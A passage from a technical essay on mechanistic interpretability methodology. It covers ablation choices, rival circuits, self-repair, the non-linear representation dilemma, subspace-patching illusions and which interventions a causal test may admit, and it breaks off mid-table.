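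Setting all twelve neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had no effect. For eight of the ten questions, disjoint subsets of the twelve each produced at least half of the full effect. By the usual standards, these subsets are rival explanations. But when Yavuz replaced the twelve neurons' values with their values from other questions about capitals, or with their average values, the margin barely changed.

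The neurons' activations were nearly constant across questions, with a typical value of 2.53 and a typical change of only 0.12. Zero ablation removed a steady signal that the model needs to answer at all, while resampling (using values from other inputs) left that signal in place. So zero ablation supports the claim that the model needs these neurons, and resampling counts against the claim that they carry information about a particular city. Neither set of interventions contains the other, so the rule that adding interventions only removes explanations doesn't determine which conclusion to keep.

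*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds that zero is an arbitrary value, and there is no reason to assume it is a neutral state for a component.

Mean ablation is not always the gentler test. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for a code-documentation task, found using replacement values from altered prompts. When averages were used instead, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Chen, Jin and colleagues found that the choice of replacement values also affects how many rival circuits there seem to be. Repeated runs of one search shared 174 of 608 connections (29%) with values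 from altered prompts, but 302 of 6,951 (4%) with zeros and the same threshold.

### How the scoring rule creates rival subsets

Yavuz's other experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of twelve neurons from a simpler question whose answer is Simba. Across three small models, this made the model favour the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to produce this effect.

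These alternatives were common when the original margin was small (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it was large (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose six neurons each lower the margin by 1, whatever the original margin is. If the margin is 2.5, any three of them flip the answer, which gives 20 smallest subsets and 10 pairs of subsets that share no neurons. If the margin is 3.5, any four are needed, and two sets of four out of six must overlap.

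The real effects were close to additive. Adding up the neurons' separate effects, with a scaling factor, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. A single explanation that states how much each neuron contributes therefore predicts most of the results. The rival subsets appear when a researcher records only whether the answer flipped. Part of the effect was also disruption, since activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by roughly 85% to 92%.

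### Copying circuits at two levels of detail

Bayat Makou and colleagues attributed 75 copying circuits to a single computation, but the circuits vary a great deal. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, three searches on words of similar frequency agreed on only 21% to 27% of connections. Yet a circuit from one search worked about as well on another search's test data as on its own.

Connections found only for words in one frequency range, such as rare words, do not seem to be specialized for that range. When the researchers added each range's connections to those shared by all conditions, accuracy on other ranges improved by 81% to 97% as much as on the range itself. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that those shared by all five lacked.

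This resolves the tie by changing what counts as a different explanation. No test ruled out the rival sets of connections, so they remain tied as accounts of exactly which connections the model uses.

The level of detail at which a circuit is defined also affects how demanding a test is. For Pythia-1.4b, the researchers scored the connections shared by all conditions in two ways. Accuracy was 0.85 higher when they left on every outgoing connection of the components involved than when they left on only the selected connections. A circuit can therefore easily pass a test of its components even if it fails a test of its specific connections.

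Other parts of the case are weaker. The added connections raised accuracy slightly more on their own frequency range, by 0.016 to 0.029. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resampling, because it nearly vanished when zeros were used instead and was not statistically significant with averages. But with zeros, the three largest models could hardly do the task, so there was little performance left to compare. With averages, the estimated advantage in those three models was larger, at about 0.05 to 0.07, though too variable to be significant.

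They also swapped internal states between words of different frequencies, and IIA was at least 0.94 in the four larger models. Each swap copied the model's whole state at the last word position. This is good evidence that later layers read the answer in the same way for rare and common words. It is weaker evidence about whether earlier layers found the answer in the same way.

### Self-repair as a graded response

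The usual explanation of backup heads is that they switch on when researchers ablate the main head. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a rival explanation, in which the supposed backup was already opposing the main component and the ablation removes what it was reacting to. They call such a component a counterweight. A single ablation can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that the supposed backup's contribution will rise.

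Intermediate changes can separate them. Ahmad and colleagues used four language models that judged statements true or false, and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer. They then set an important neuron to a series of values, or doses, written λ. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. A backup should do little until the signal falls below some level. A counterweight should respond in proportion:

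contribution = baseline + γλ, with γ negative

The researchers fitted a line to each component's contribution at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested the line at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of the component's range. Of the 81 components they examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name-completion task followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

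This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least within the normal range of activations. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out other smooth curves. They also chose the 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may be different elsewhere.

The dose scale also helps explain why different ablations give different results. Suppose a neuron's value is 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner. The midpoint is 3, so a value v corresponds to a dose of v − 3. Setting the neuron to 3 removes the difference between true and false, but setting it to 0 gives a dose of −3. This is well past the false statement's dose of −1, so zeroing the neuron reverses and exaggerates its signal instead of removing it.

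*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) provides partial support from another model, Pythia-410M. It reports that as ten heads that fetch information from earlier in the text were removed one at a time, the backup response grew, and heads that normally suppress the word about to be copied gradually stopped doing so. But when only the direct connections from those ten heads to the backup heads were cut, the backup heads barely responded. Backup heads that react only to what they receive directly would have responded to that cut too, so at least some of the compensation in this model must travel by other routes.

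## What happens when any alignment map is allowed

Most of these experiments varied the interventions while keeping to the same kind of alignment map. Enlarging the class of permitted maps has the opposite effect to enlarging the permitted set of interventions. Write V for the class of maps and Q for the permitted set. An algorithm fits a network if

some map in V makes the two agree on every intervention in Q

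An algorithm must pass the test for every intervention in Q, but it needs only one map in V that passes them all. Adding maps to V therefore never rules out an algorithm that already fits, and it may let others fit too. It also can't lower the best available IIA. Circuit M's score, for example, rose from 0.5 to 1 when the recoded map became available.

This applies to claims about the algorithm alone, since a full explanation has one fixed map.

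### An older problem about rocks

Philosophers faced the same difficulty in asking what makes a physical object a computer. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace the best-known arguments to Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992), who argued that on a naive definition almost any object implements almost any computation. Suppose a rock passes through four different physical states in four seconds, and a program passes through the states A, B, A, B. If the rock's first and third states count as A and the others as B, the rock has run the program. The same four physical states could also be mapped to the states of a different program.

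David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an object implements a computation only if the two match across the states the object could have been in, as well as the sequence it went through. Each part of the computation must also correspond to a separate part of the object, with the same causal relations between the parts. A rock fails both requirements. Interchange interventions seem to impose both requirements on neural networks, because they test what would have happened if one part had been in a different state.

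### A theorem for neural networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that these requirements are not enough. Their maps translate each layer's activations into new coordinates, and separate coordinates stand for the algorithm's variables. If the translation can be any one-to-one function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

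1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with one unit per variable in the right order and a spare unit in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm on ordinary runs.

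An appendix proves that the second condition holds with probability 1 for transformers (the usual design for language models) with random starting weights, if rounding is ignored. The third condition can fail in theory, but the paper cites evidence that language models can produce nearly all their possible outputs in practice.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network computes XOR from inputs x₁ and x₂, and has a hidden layer of two real-valued units. The four inputs produce four hidden states, which a researcher recodes like this:

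| Input | New coordinates |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) |

Either coordinate alone now identifies the input, so it determines any variable that an algorithm could compute from the input. If the first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable M, an interchange with base (0, 0) and source (1, 0) gives the coordinates (3, 1). No ordinary run produces this pair, so the researcher can decode it into any activations not already assigned to another pair.

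Now consider two rival algorithms:

- M is x₁, and the output is 1 if M and x₂ differ. After the interchange, M is 1 and the predicted output is 1.
- M is 1 if both inputs are 1, and the output is 1 if at least one input is 1 and M is 0. After the interchange, M is 0 and the predicted output is 0.

The researcher makes the first algorithm fit by decoding (3, 1) into activations that produce an output of 1, and the second by decoding it into activations that produce 0. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. There are infinitely many of them because a small enough change leaves the output the same, so each of the twelve mixed pairs can have its own. Both algorithms reach an IIA of 1, and neither construction uses any fact about how the network computes XOR.

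The general proof repeats this layer by layer. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the result an even stronger triviality argument than the older ones because it satisfies a causal definition of implementation. Zaghw and colleagues point out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where a variable is represented, and that assigning each variable its own group of units is meant to supply this information. After the recoding above, however, every coordinate contains all the information, so any variable can be assigned to any coordinate, and the assignment says almost nothing about where the variable is represented.

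The theorem covers only what Sutter, Minder and colleagues call input-restricted interventions. Each new value must be one that the variable takes on some input, possibly after earlier interventions of the same kind. The appendix extends the recoding to all remaining activations, but only to keep it one-to-one, and gives no guarantee about the outputs that other values produce. In the XOR example, fixing the first coordinate at 2.5 could produce any output. The restriction applies to each coordinate separately, so it still allows combinations such as (3, 1), a state that the network never enters by itself. The proof depends on such states.

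### Maps learned from data

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues searched for maps with distributed alignment search, which gradually adjusts a map until the network's outputs after interchange interventions match the algorithm's predictions. They then compared IIA on new inputs for plain maps that use groups of units as they are, linear maps that rotate a layer's activations, and non-linear maps made from a reversible neural network.

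One task was to compare two pairs of objects, as circuit M does. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units each. With linear maps, circuit M fitted much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but with non-linear maps it fitted nearly perfectly in every layer. The apparent evidence about where the network makes the comparisons therefore depended on allowing only linear maps.

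An algorithm that copies the first object and computes everything else in one step scored about 50% with all three kinds of map. A map that changed nothing would do as well, because the copied object almost never matches the second one, so the intervention reverses the right answer in half of all cases. No two of 1.28 million inputs had identical activations, so the information was available. But in the third layer, the closest states that agreed on both comparisons were about 45 times closer together than the closest states that did not, so the map had to separate very similar states. The map could memorize 1,000 training interventions with over 99% accuracy, but never exceeded 55% on a training set of 1.28 million.

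Non-linear maps also reached more than 80% IIA on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. In the language-model experiments on name completion, the algorithm's one variable recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger of the four Pythia models learned this task, but non-linear maps fitted the algorithm almost perfectly to untrained versions of all four.

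These untrained networks fail the theorem's fifth condition, and a simple test would detect them. When base and source are the same input, IIA equals ordinary accuracy, which is no better than chance for these networks. The high scores come from pairs of different inputs, where the map can supply the computation that the network lacks.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues ran an experiment with a known answer, which is more informative about trained networks. Let a, b and c each be true if two objects match. The output is 1 if b is true and at least one of a and c is true. One algorithm computes "a and b" and "b and c", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "a or c", then checks whether that and b are both true. They trained networks to follow one algorithm or the other in their second layer, then tested both algorithms there.

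| Algorithm the network was trained to follow | Map | IIA of that algorithm | IIA of its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| two ANDs, then OR | linear | about 1 | about 0.75 |
| two ANDs, then OR | non-linear | about 1 | nearly 1 |
| OR, then AND | linear | about 1 | about 0.65 |
| OR, then AND | non-linear | 1 | 1 |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases. Non-linear maps made the two almost indistinguishable, although the interventions were of the same kind.

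### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, as many researchers already do. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) points out that three common ways of finding features (principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders and rotation-based alignment search) all measure a feature by projecting activations onto a line. Geiger, Harding and Icard partly justify this restriction on the grounds that later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information.

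Allowing only linear alignment maps may exclude real mechanisms. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols and store it non-linearly, using the direction of the activations for the symbol and their size for its position. They know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has been shown to be non-linear, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because most searches look only for linear variables.

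Linear maps can also seem to reveal mechanisms that a network doesn't have. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with two unrelated directions in a layer. Suppose one direction, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and nothing later in the network uses it. Another direction, n, controls the verb, which is plural if n is above 0. For the singular subjects "man" and "woman", n is −2.

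A linear map can record these two values as g and r, where r = n − 2g. For "man", g is −1 and r is 0. If we change g to 1, its value for "woman", and leave r alone, decoding gives n = r + 2g = 2, so the verb becomes plural. The map created this link between gender and the verb's number, but the intervention makes it look as though the network uses gender to choose the number.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever one direction separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the variation within each group. The last condition matters because the map magnifies that variation along with the distance between groups. Sun and Toneva permit only linear maps that never magnify activations, which would rule out some of these constructions. Rotations meet this requirement, though, and a similar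 theorem holds for them under stricter conditions.

They found such features in real models by rotating a layer and then applying a linear map to just two of its coordinates. In Pythia-1b, the subject's gender appeared to control the number of the verb. This is an implausible mechanism, and the model's ordinary outputs already contradict it. Two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B is more worrying, because a published benchmark had proposed that the model stores whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

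Several checks suggest that it was not the real one:

- Deleting the two coordinates reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random coordinates left it at 99.1%.
- The same carry signal could be made to change the answer by amounts other than 10.
- The direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, which the model does compute, the two directions were not at right angles.

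The deletion result alone would be inconclusive, because other components can compensate for a missing one. The second check is more damaging because, if the method can link the carry to an arbitrary change in the answer, its success with 10 is poor evidence that the model makes that link. The model may still store a carry somewhere else, perhaps non-linearly. There is also no precise definition of when two directions are "causally unrelated", and the paper gives only conditions that it claims are sufficient.

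### Charging for complexity

Another remedy is to allow any map but penalize complicated ones. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a non-linear map with eight layers fitted the name-completion algorithm at every stage of training, even before the model could do the task. By the end of training, one or two layers were enough. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. The complexity of the map needed for a good fit therefore seems to reflect what the network has learned.

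It is hard to decide how large the penalty should be. Suppose a linear map has an IIA of 0.90 and an eight-layer map has an IIA of 1. The eight-layer map scores higher with a penalty of 0.01 per layer (0.92 to 0.90), but lower with a penalty of 0.02 (0.84 to 0.90). The definition of causal abstraction does not specify the penalty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues compare the problem to an earlier dispute about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable rather than read it, and researchers proposed several ways to adjust for this but did not agree on one.

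### Control, explanation and new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their permissive definition of implementation. They argue that even a contrived map gives perfect control over the network for every question the algorithm can answer, and that a researcher can change one variable without disturbing the others. In their view, such a map shows that the network implements the algorithm, but it need not explain the network's behaviour. They also describe the maps as too hard to learn even with a reversible neural network, but that was true only of the algorithm that copies the first object.

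The XOR example supports this distinction. A researcher with the recoding can make the network produce whatever either algorithm predicts. But to construct the recoding, the researcher must already know all those predictions and which activations produce which output. The recoding therefore gives real control over the network but no new information about how it solves the task.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think a good explanation should usually also predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging each pair separately, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

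Testing a map on new inputs eliminates some bad maps. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, even complex maps failed on the untrained Pythia model. They present this in the main text as a general failure to generalize, but in the appendix they report it only for the untrained model. In the trained model, non-linear maps still fitted perfectly and linear maps fairly well.

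New inputs of the same kind are not always enough, though. In the experiment with two known algorithms, the test inputs were new random vectors, and non-linear maps fitted the wrong algorithm almost perfectly. The untrained networks that scored above 80% on the comparison task also did so on new inputs. A harder test would be to train the map on one kind of object and test it on another, as in the example of the arrows.

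## Which interventions a test may include

Adding interventions to a test can only rule explanations out, so a researcher who wanted to break every tie might permit any change to a network's activations. But then the only explanation to pass might be the whole network itself. Also, some changes don't test the variable the researcher had in mind, and others put the network into states where it does things it never does without intervention.

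### Woodward's conditions

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward sets out what a change must be like to count as an intervention on a variable X, when the question is whether X affects Y:

1. The change affects X.
2. It overrides X's usual causes, so that X depends on the change alone.
3. It affects Y, if at all, only through X.
4. It is statistically independent of anything that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.

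In the digit-adding network, overwriting the activations at L1 meets the first two conditions. It would fail the third if it also altered the network's copy of the last digit, z. It would fail the fourth if the researcher tended to choose large replacement sums when z was large, because the totals would then rise with the replacement values even if the network ignored L1.

Woodward also requires an intervention to be possible in principle, though not necessarily in practice. This excludes contradictory changes, such as making the upper half of a picture entirely black while leaving no black pixels in its left half. The requirement hardly limits interventions on a neural network, because a line of code can set any activation to any number.

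The third condition is hard to meet in tests that patch a subspace. A subspace consists of one or more directions in a layer's activation space, and most directions involve many units. Patching a subspace therefore usually changes many units at once, and some of them may have their own effects on the output.

### A pathway that ordinary inputs never use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Its smallest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units h₁, h₂ and h₃ have the values x, 0 and x. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not depend on h₁. The paper calls h₂ dormant because it stays at 0 on every ordinary input but would affect the output if it changed.

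Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and a researcher patches the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally:

1. The value of a state along this direction is (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which is 1/√2 for the base and 5/√2 for the source.
2. Moving the base state along the direction until it has the source's value adds 2 to h₁ and 2 to h₂.
3. The hidden state is now (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

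| What the researcher patches | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ combined | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The combined patch works as well as patching h₃, although neither h₁ nor h₂ has any effect when patched alone. The difference between the two inputs comes from h₁, and the effect on the output comes from h₂.

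This patch fails Woodward's third condition as an intervention on h₁, because it also changes h₂. But it passes as an intervention on the sum h₁ + h₂, because it raises the sum from 1 to 5 without changing h₃ or the difference h₁ − h₂. So we can't tell whether the patch meets Woodward's conditions until we specify the network's variables.

An appendix to the paper makes the same point by rotating the coordinates. In simplified form, let s = h₁ + h₂ and e = h₂ + h₃ − h₁. The output equals s + e. On ordinary inputs, s is x and e is 0, so s carries the signal and e is dormant. Patching h₃ from 1 to 5 leaves s at 1 and raises e from 0 to 4, so in these coordinates the patch on h₃ is the one that uses a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this example. They argue that a comparable recoding in a real network would have to mix activations from components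 that do different jobs.

Their main evidence comes from GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that records which name comes first, both in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and in the residual stream. An MLP layer is a block of units that processes each word position separately, and the residual stream is the running total to which every component adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

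| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| the direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| all the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that later computation ignores. For the residual stream, the researchers counted only what three important heads ignore. In the MLP layer, removing the disconnected part destroyed most of the effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. They also applied a patch to an MLP layer with random weights and added the resulting change in its output to the real layer's output. This had an even larger effect than patching the direction in the trained layer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the original patch had located something the layer had learned.

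Makelov and colleagues expect the same thing wherever an unused MLP layer sits between two communicating components. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 units and its output has 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from the output. Information about the input can easily end up in those dimensions.

### The case against calling it an illusion

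In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test also rejects explanations that everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, the obvious direction is h₃ alone, which is (0, 0, 1). It splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching h₃ gives an output of 5, but patching the connected part gives only 1.8, so by this test h₃ would be an illusion too.

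The result of 1.8 for h₃ depends on leaving the connected part at its original, short length. Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length 1. When the connected part is stretched to that length, it adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden state and the output is 5, so h₃ passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because its connected part points the same way. Without stretching, the illusory direction's connected part gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the 1.8 for h₃. Neither version of the test picks out the illusory direction in this network. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where different directions can have different connected parts.

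Wu and colleagues also have a more general argument. A layer's activations vary in whatever ways the inputs make them vary, and there is no reason why this variation should avoid directions that the next layer ignores. They regard the results as facts about how the network distributes information. On their reading, the three-unit network computes x − x + x:

output = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃

Patching the first term changes the sum to 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. The network then has two ways of copying its input, and a third term normally cancels one of them. Makelov and colleagues also consider this reading but find it implausible for language models, because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would need its own pair of cancelling signals.

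The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 experiment. The MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues see as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a patch can remove half of a preference by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, which changes no answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so each may contribute a good deal without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues' other criticism, of an experiment on factual recall, is stronger. Each direction in that experiment was learned from a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so its success is weak evidence about how the model recalls facts in general.

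Both readings of the three-unit network are correct, because each is a recoding of the other. For GPT-2, the random-weights result and the failure of the whole-layer patch favour Makelov and colleagues on the narrower question of whether this layer normally provides the model with information about which name came first.

### How far patched states are from natural ones

An off-distribution intervention puts the network into an internal state that no ordinary input produces. Ordinary hidden states always have the form (x, 0, x), so the combined patch is off-distribution, but so is patching h₃. Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions stay within the range of natural variation by construction. The swapped values do stay within that range, but the resulting mixture may not.

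*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) considers a setting where the natural states of a class lie within a fixed distance of its centre. It proves that patching coordinates one at a time across every pair of states eventually produces unnatural states. For example, suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The states (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both inside the disc, but copying the first coordinate of the first state into the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside it, about 1.27 from the centre. Patching always produces natural states only if the set of natural states already contains every combination of its coordinate values.

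The paper also compared natural and altered states for three methods: adding the difference between two averages, rebuilding activations from a dictionary of learned features, and patching learned subspaces. It describes divergence between the two as common in practice as well as in theory.

Whether a divergence matters depends on whether later computation responds to it and whether the explanation was supposed to cover that response. Distance alone doesn't show this. In the three-unit network, patching h₃ gives a state about 2.8 from the nearest natural one, while the combined patch gives a state about 2.4 away. A rule that rejected the more distant state would reject the h₃ patch, which is the one Makelov and colleagues trust. Setting h₁ to 1,000 would take the network much further from its natural states but leave the output unchanged.

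Some tied explanations can be separated only by putting the network in unnatural states. In the OR network, A and B always have the same value on ordinary inputs, and every test that separated the explanations {A}, {B} and {A, B} gave A and B different values. Separating the explanations of the four-copy network also required unnatural states. A researcher who banned such states would have to call the degeneracy in the OR network genuine, even though {A} is wrong about what happens when A fails.

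Neither side of the dispute needs to go that far. Makelov and colleagues rely on patches to whole components, which also create unnatural mixtures. They object to effects that depend on a disconnected part. A has no such part, so fixing A at 0 should be a fair test by their standards. Wu and colleagues treat any response as a fact about the network, so for them an explanation fails if it claims to predict the response and gets it wrong.

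Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues disagree more about successful interventions than about failed ones. Suppose two explanations do equally well on natural states, but patching along a specially chosen direction produces the output that only one of them predicts. Wu and colleagues would count this in that explanation's favour if the result held up on new examples. Makelov and colleagues would first want evidence that the network uses the direction without patching. This requirement seems right if the explanation is about ordinary operation. If it is about what the network would do after an edit, it must also account for the dormant pathway that the patch activates.

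### When every failure can be blamed on the experiment

Even with an agreed list of interventions, someone has to decide whether an experiment carried one of them out. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how this decision can make a model impossible to refute.

In one example, Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia believes that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution, with a mean of 0. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia says that he must have intervened on A as well. He keeps trying until B is 5 and A has its usual distribution, and she takes this as confirmation.

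With Omar's data, the model in which B causes A predicts a mean of 2.5 for A when B is 5. Someone who believed that model could likewise dismiss Omar's last experiment on the grounds that he had changed A too.

Jørgensen and colleagues define an interpretation as a rule that says which of a model's interventions, if any, each real action counts as. A model is valid under an interpretation if its prediction is correct whenever an action counts as an intervention. Sofia's rule counts an action as an intervention exactly when the model's prediction is correct, so every model that fits the ordinary data is valid under it, whichever way the model's arrows point.

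The circularity is hard to avoid because it follows from four requirements that each sound reasonable:

- Matching: if an action has the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- Consistency: an action can't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Independence from the list: whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the researcher has listed.
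- No new dependencies: if an action makes variables depend on each other in a way that the model's graph rules out, it counts as no intervention at all.

Suppose an action changes the data and counts as the intervention d. It creates no new dependencies, so some intervention b in the model, perhaps one that changes every variable, predicts the result exactly. If we add b to the list, the action counts as b by matching, and it still counts as d by independence from the list. Consistency then requires b and d to predict the same result, so d's prediction was correct. Therefore, no action that counts as an intervention can contradict the model.

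A researcher who wants a refutable model must therefore give up at least one requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues give a rule for each case.

| Requirement given up | Rule | What can refute a model |
|---|---|---|
| matching | count only interventions that cut variables off from their causes | an action that cuts off one variable but only alters how another depends on its causes |
| consistency | count an action as an intervention on any variable it sets as intended, whatever else it changes | an action that changes several variables |
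| independence from the list | if no listed intervention predicts the result, use a fixed ranking to choose one that sets its own variables correctly | an action whose result no listed intervention predicts |
| no new dependencies | let actions create dependencies | an action that creates one the graph rules out |

These rules have drawbacks. If Omar's first attempt counts as an intervention on B, it refutes Sofia's model even if A causes B, because he changed A by accident. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also consider counting only the simplest action that sets a variable as intended, but the result then depends on the measure of simplicity. Suppose three positions on the left have rewards of +1, −1 and +1, and a model predicts that going left earns +1 two times in three. The model is right if the simplest way to go left is to choose one of these positions at random, but wrong if it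 is to walk to the nearest one and that position has the reward of −1.

Jørgensen and colleagues treat neural networks as an exception at the level of single activations. Designers build a network as a causal model with known connections, so nobody has to infer from the output whether a line of code has set a unit to 0. It is less clear what counts as changing one of an explanation's own variables. During training, distributed alignment search decides this by checking whether the explanation's prediction came true, much as Sofia did. The explanation becomes refutable only when the researcher freezes the learned map from variables to activations and tries it on new cases. A researcher who drops an intervention because the explanation failed on it also needs a reason independent of that failure.

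Even when the map between two models is fixed, someone can misinterpret an intervention. In another of their examples, a low-level variable takes the values 1 to 4, and the high-level model records it as two independent binary digits. Every permitted intervention sets the low-level variable and therefore both digits. The high-level model is a τ-abstraction and fits exactly. But someone who sees the second digit become 0 and treats this as an intervention on that digit alone will wrongly expect the first digit to stay random.

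### Inputs as part of the permitted set

Every test also runs on some input, and restricting the inputs can create ties just as restricting the interventions can. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, gives a small example. A network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. It copies X₁ to an internal variable, X₃, and then to the output, and X₂ has no effect on the output. The proposed explanation is a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, in which each variable copies the one before. The alignment map reads Y₂ from X₃ and Y₃ from the output, but Y₁ from X₂, the wrong input.

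| Inputs (X₁, X₂) | Network's output | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

If the two inputs always match, only the first two rows can occur. Fixing Y₂ corresponds to fixing X₃, and both models then output the fixed value. The explanation therefore passes every test that uses ordinary runs or fixes the intermediate variable, although it has the wrong input as the cause. The image classifiers that Khanzadeh and colleagues trained had a similar problem, because colour and size always matched in their training data.

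One commenter replied that no limited range of inputs can determine what happens outside it. For any explanation that fits a network on n inputs, there is another network that behaves identically on those n and differently on the next one, for example by adding 1 to its output. The post's author agreed, but said the puzzle was that the explanation misdescribes the mechanism even on the two inputs where all its predictions are right.

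Another commenter defended explanations that hold only on a narrow range, since networks often learn rules that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones. Such an explanation should state its condition, in this case X₁ = X₂. The author replied that the condition would make the predictions correct but not make the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

The author is right about this because the post's definition allows interventions only on intermediate variables. Claiming that X₂ causes the output means claiming that changing X₂ while X₁ stays the same would make a difference. Making that change to (1, 1) produces the input (1, 0), which the restriction excludes. Stating the condition shows readers where the predictions hold, but the condition also excludes the one kind of test that bears on which input the network uses. If mismatched inputs are admissible, "it reads X₁" and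 "it reads X₂" only appear equivalent, even if the network never receives such an input in use.

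## Whether any set of interventions is privileged

Whether the explanation with the wrong input ties with the right one depends on whether mismatched inputs are admissible. Such verdicts would depend less on a particular researcher's tests if a tie counted as genuine only when it held no matter which admissible interventions were added to the permitted set.

If there is a largest admissible set, two explanations that are equivalent under it are also equivalent under every smaller set, so there is no need to check the enlargements one by one. The proposal gives a definite answer once we know which interventions the largest set contains, but it doesn't specify them.

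### Three ties under five rules

Three earlier examples show how much depends on the choice:

- In the OR network, the one-unit circuits {A} and {B} both reproduce the output.
- The four-copy network outputs 1 if at least two copies are on. Its rival explanation requires at least three.
- Circuits M and M* both judge whether two pairs show the same relation, and they agree on all sixteen inputs. Here M* is the network and M is the rival explanation.

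| Admissible changes | {A} and {B} | Thresholds of two and three | M and M* |
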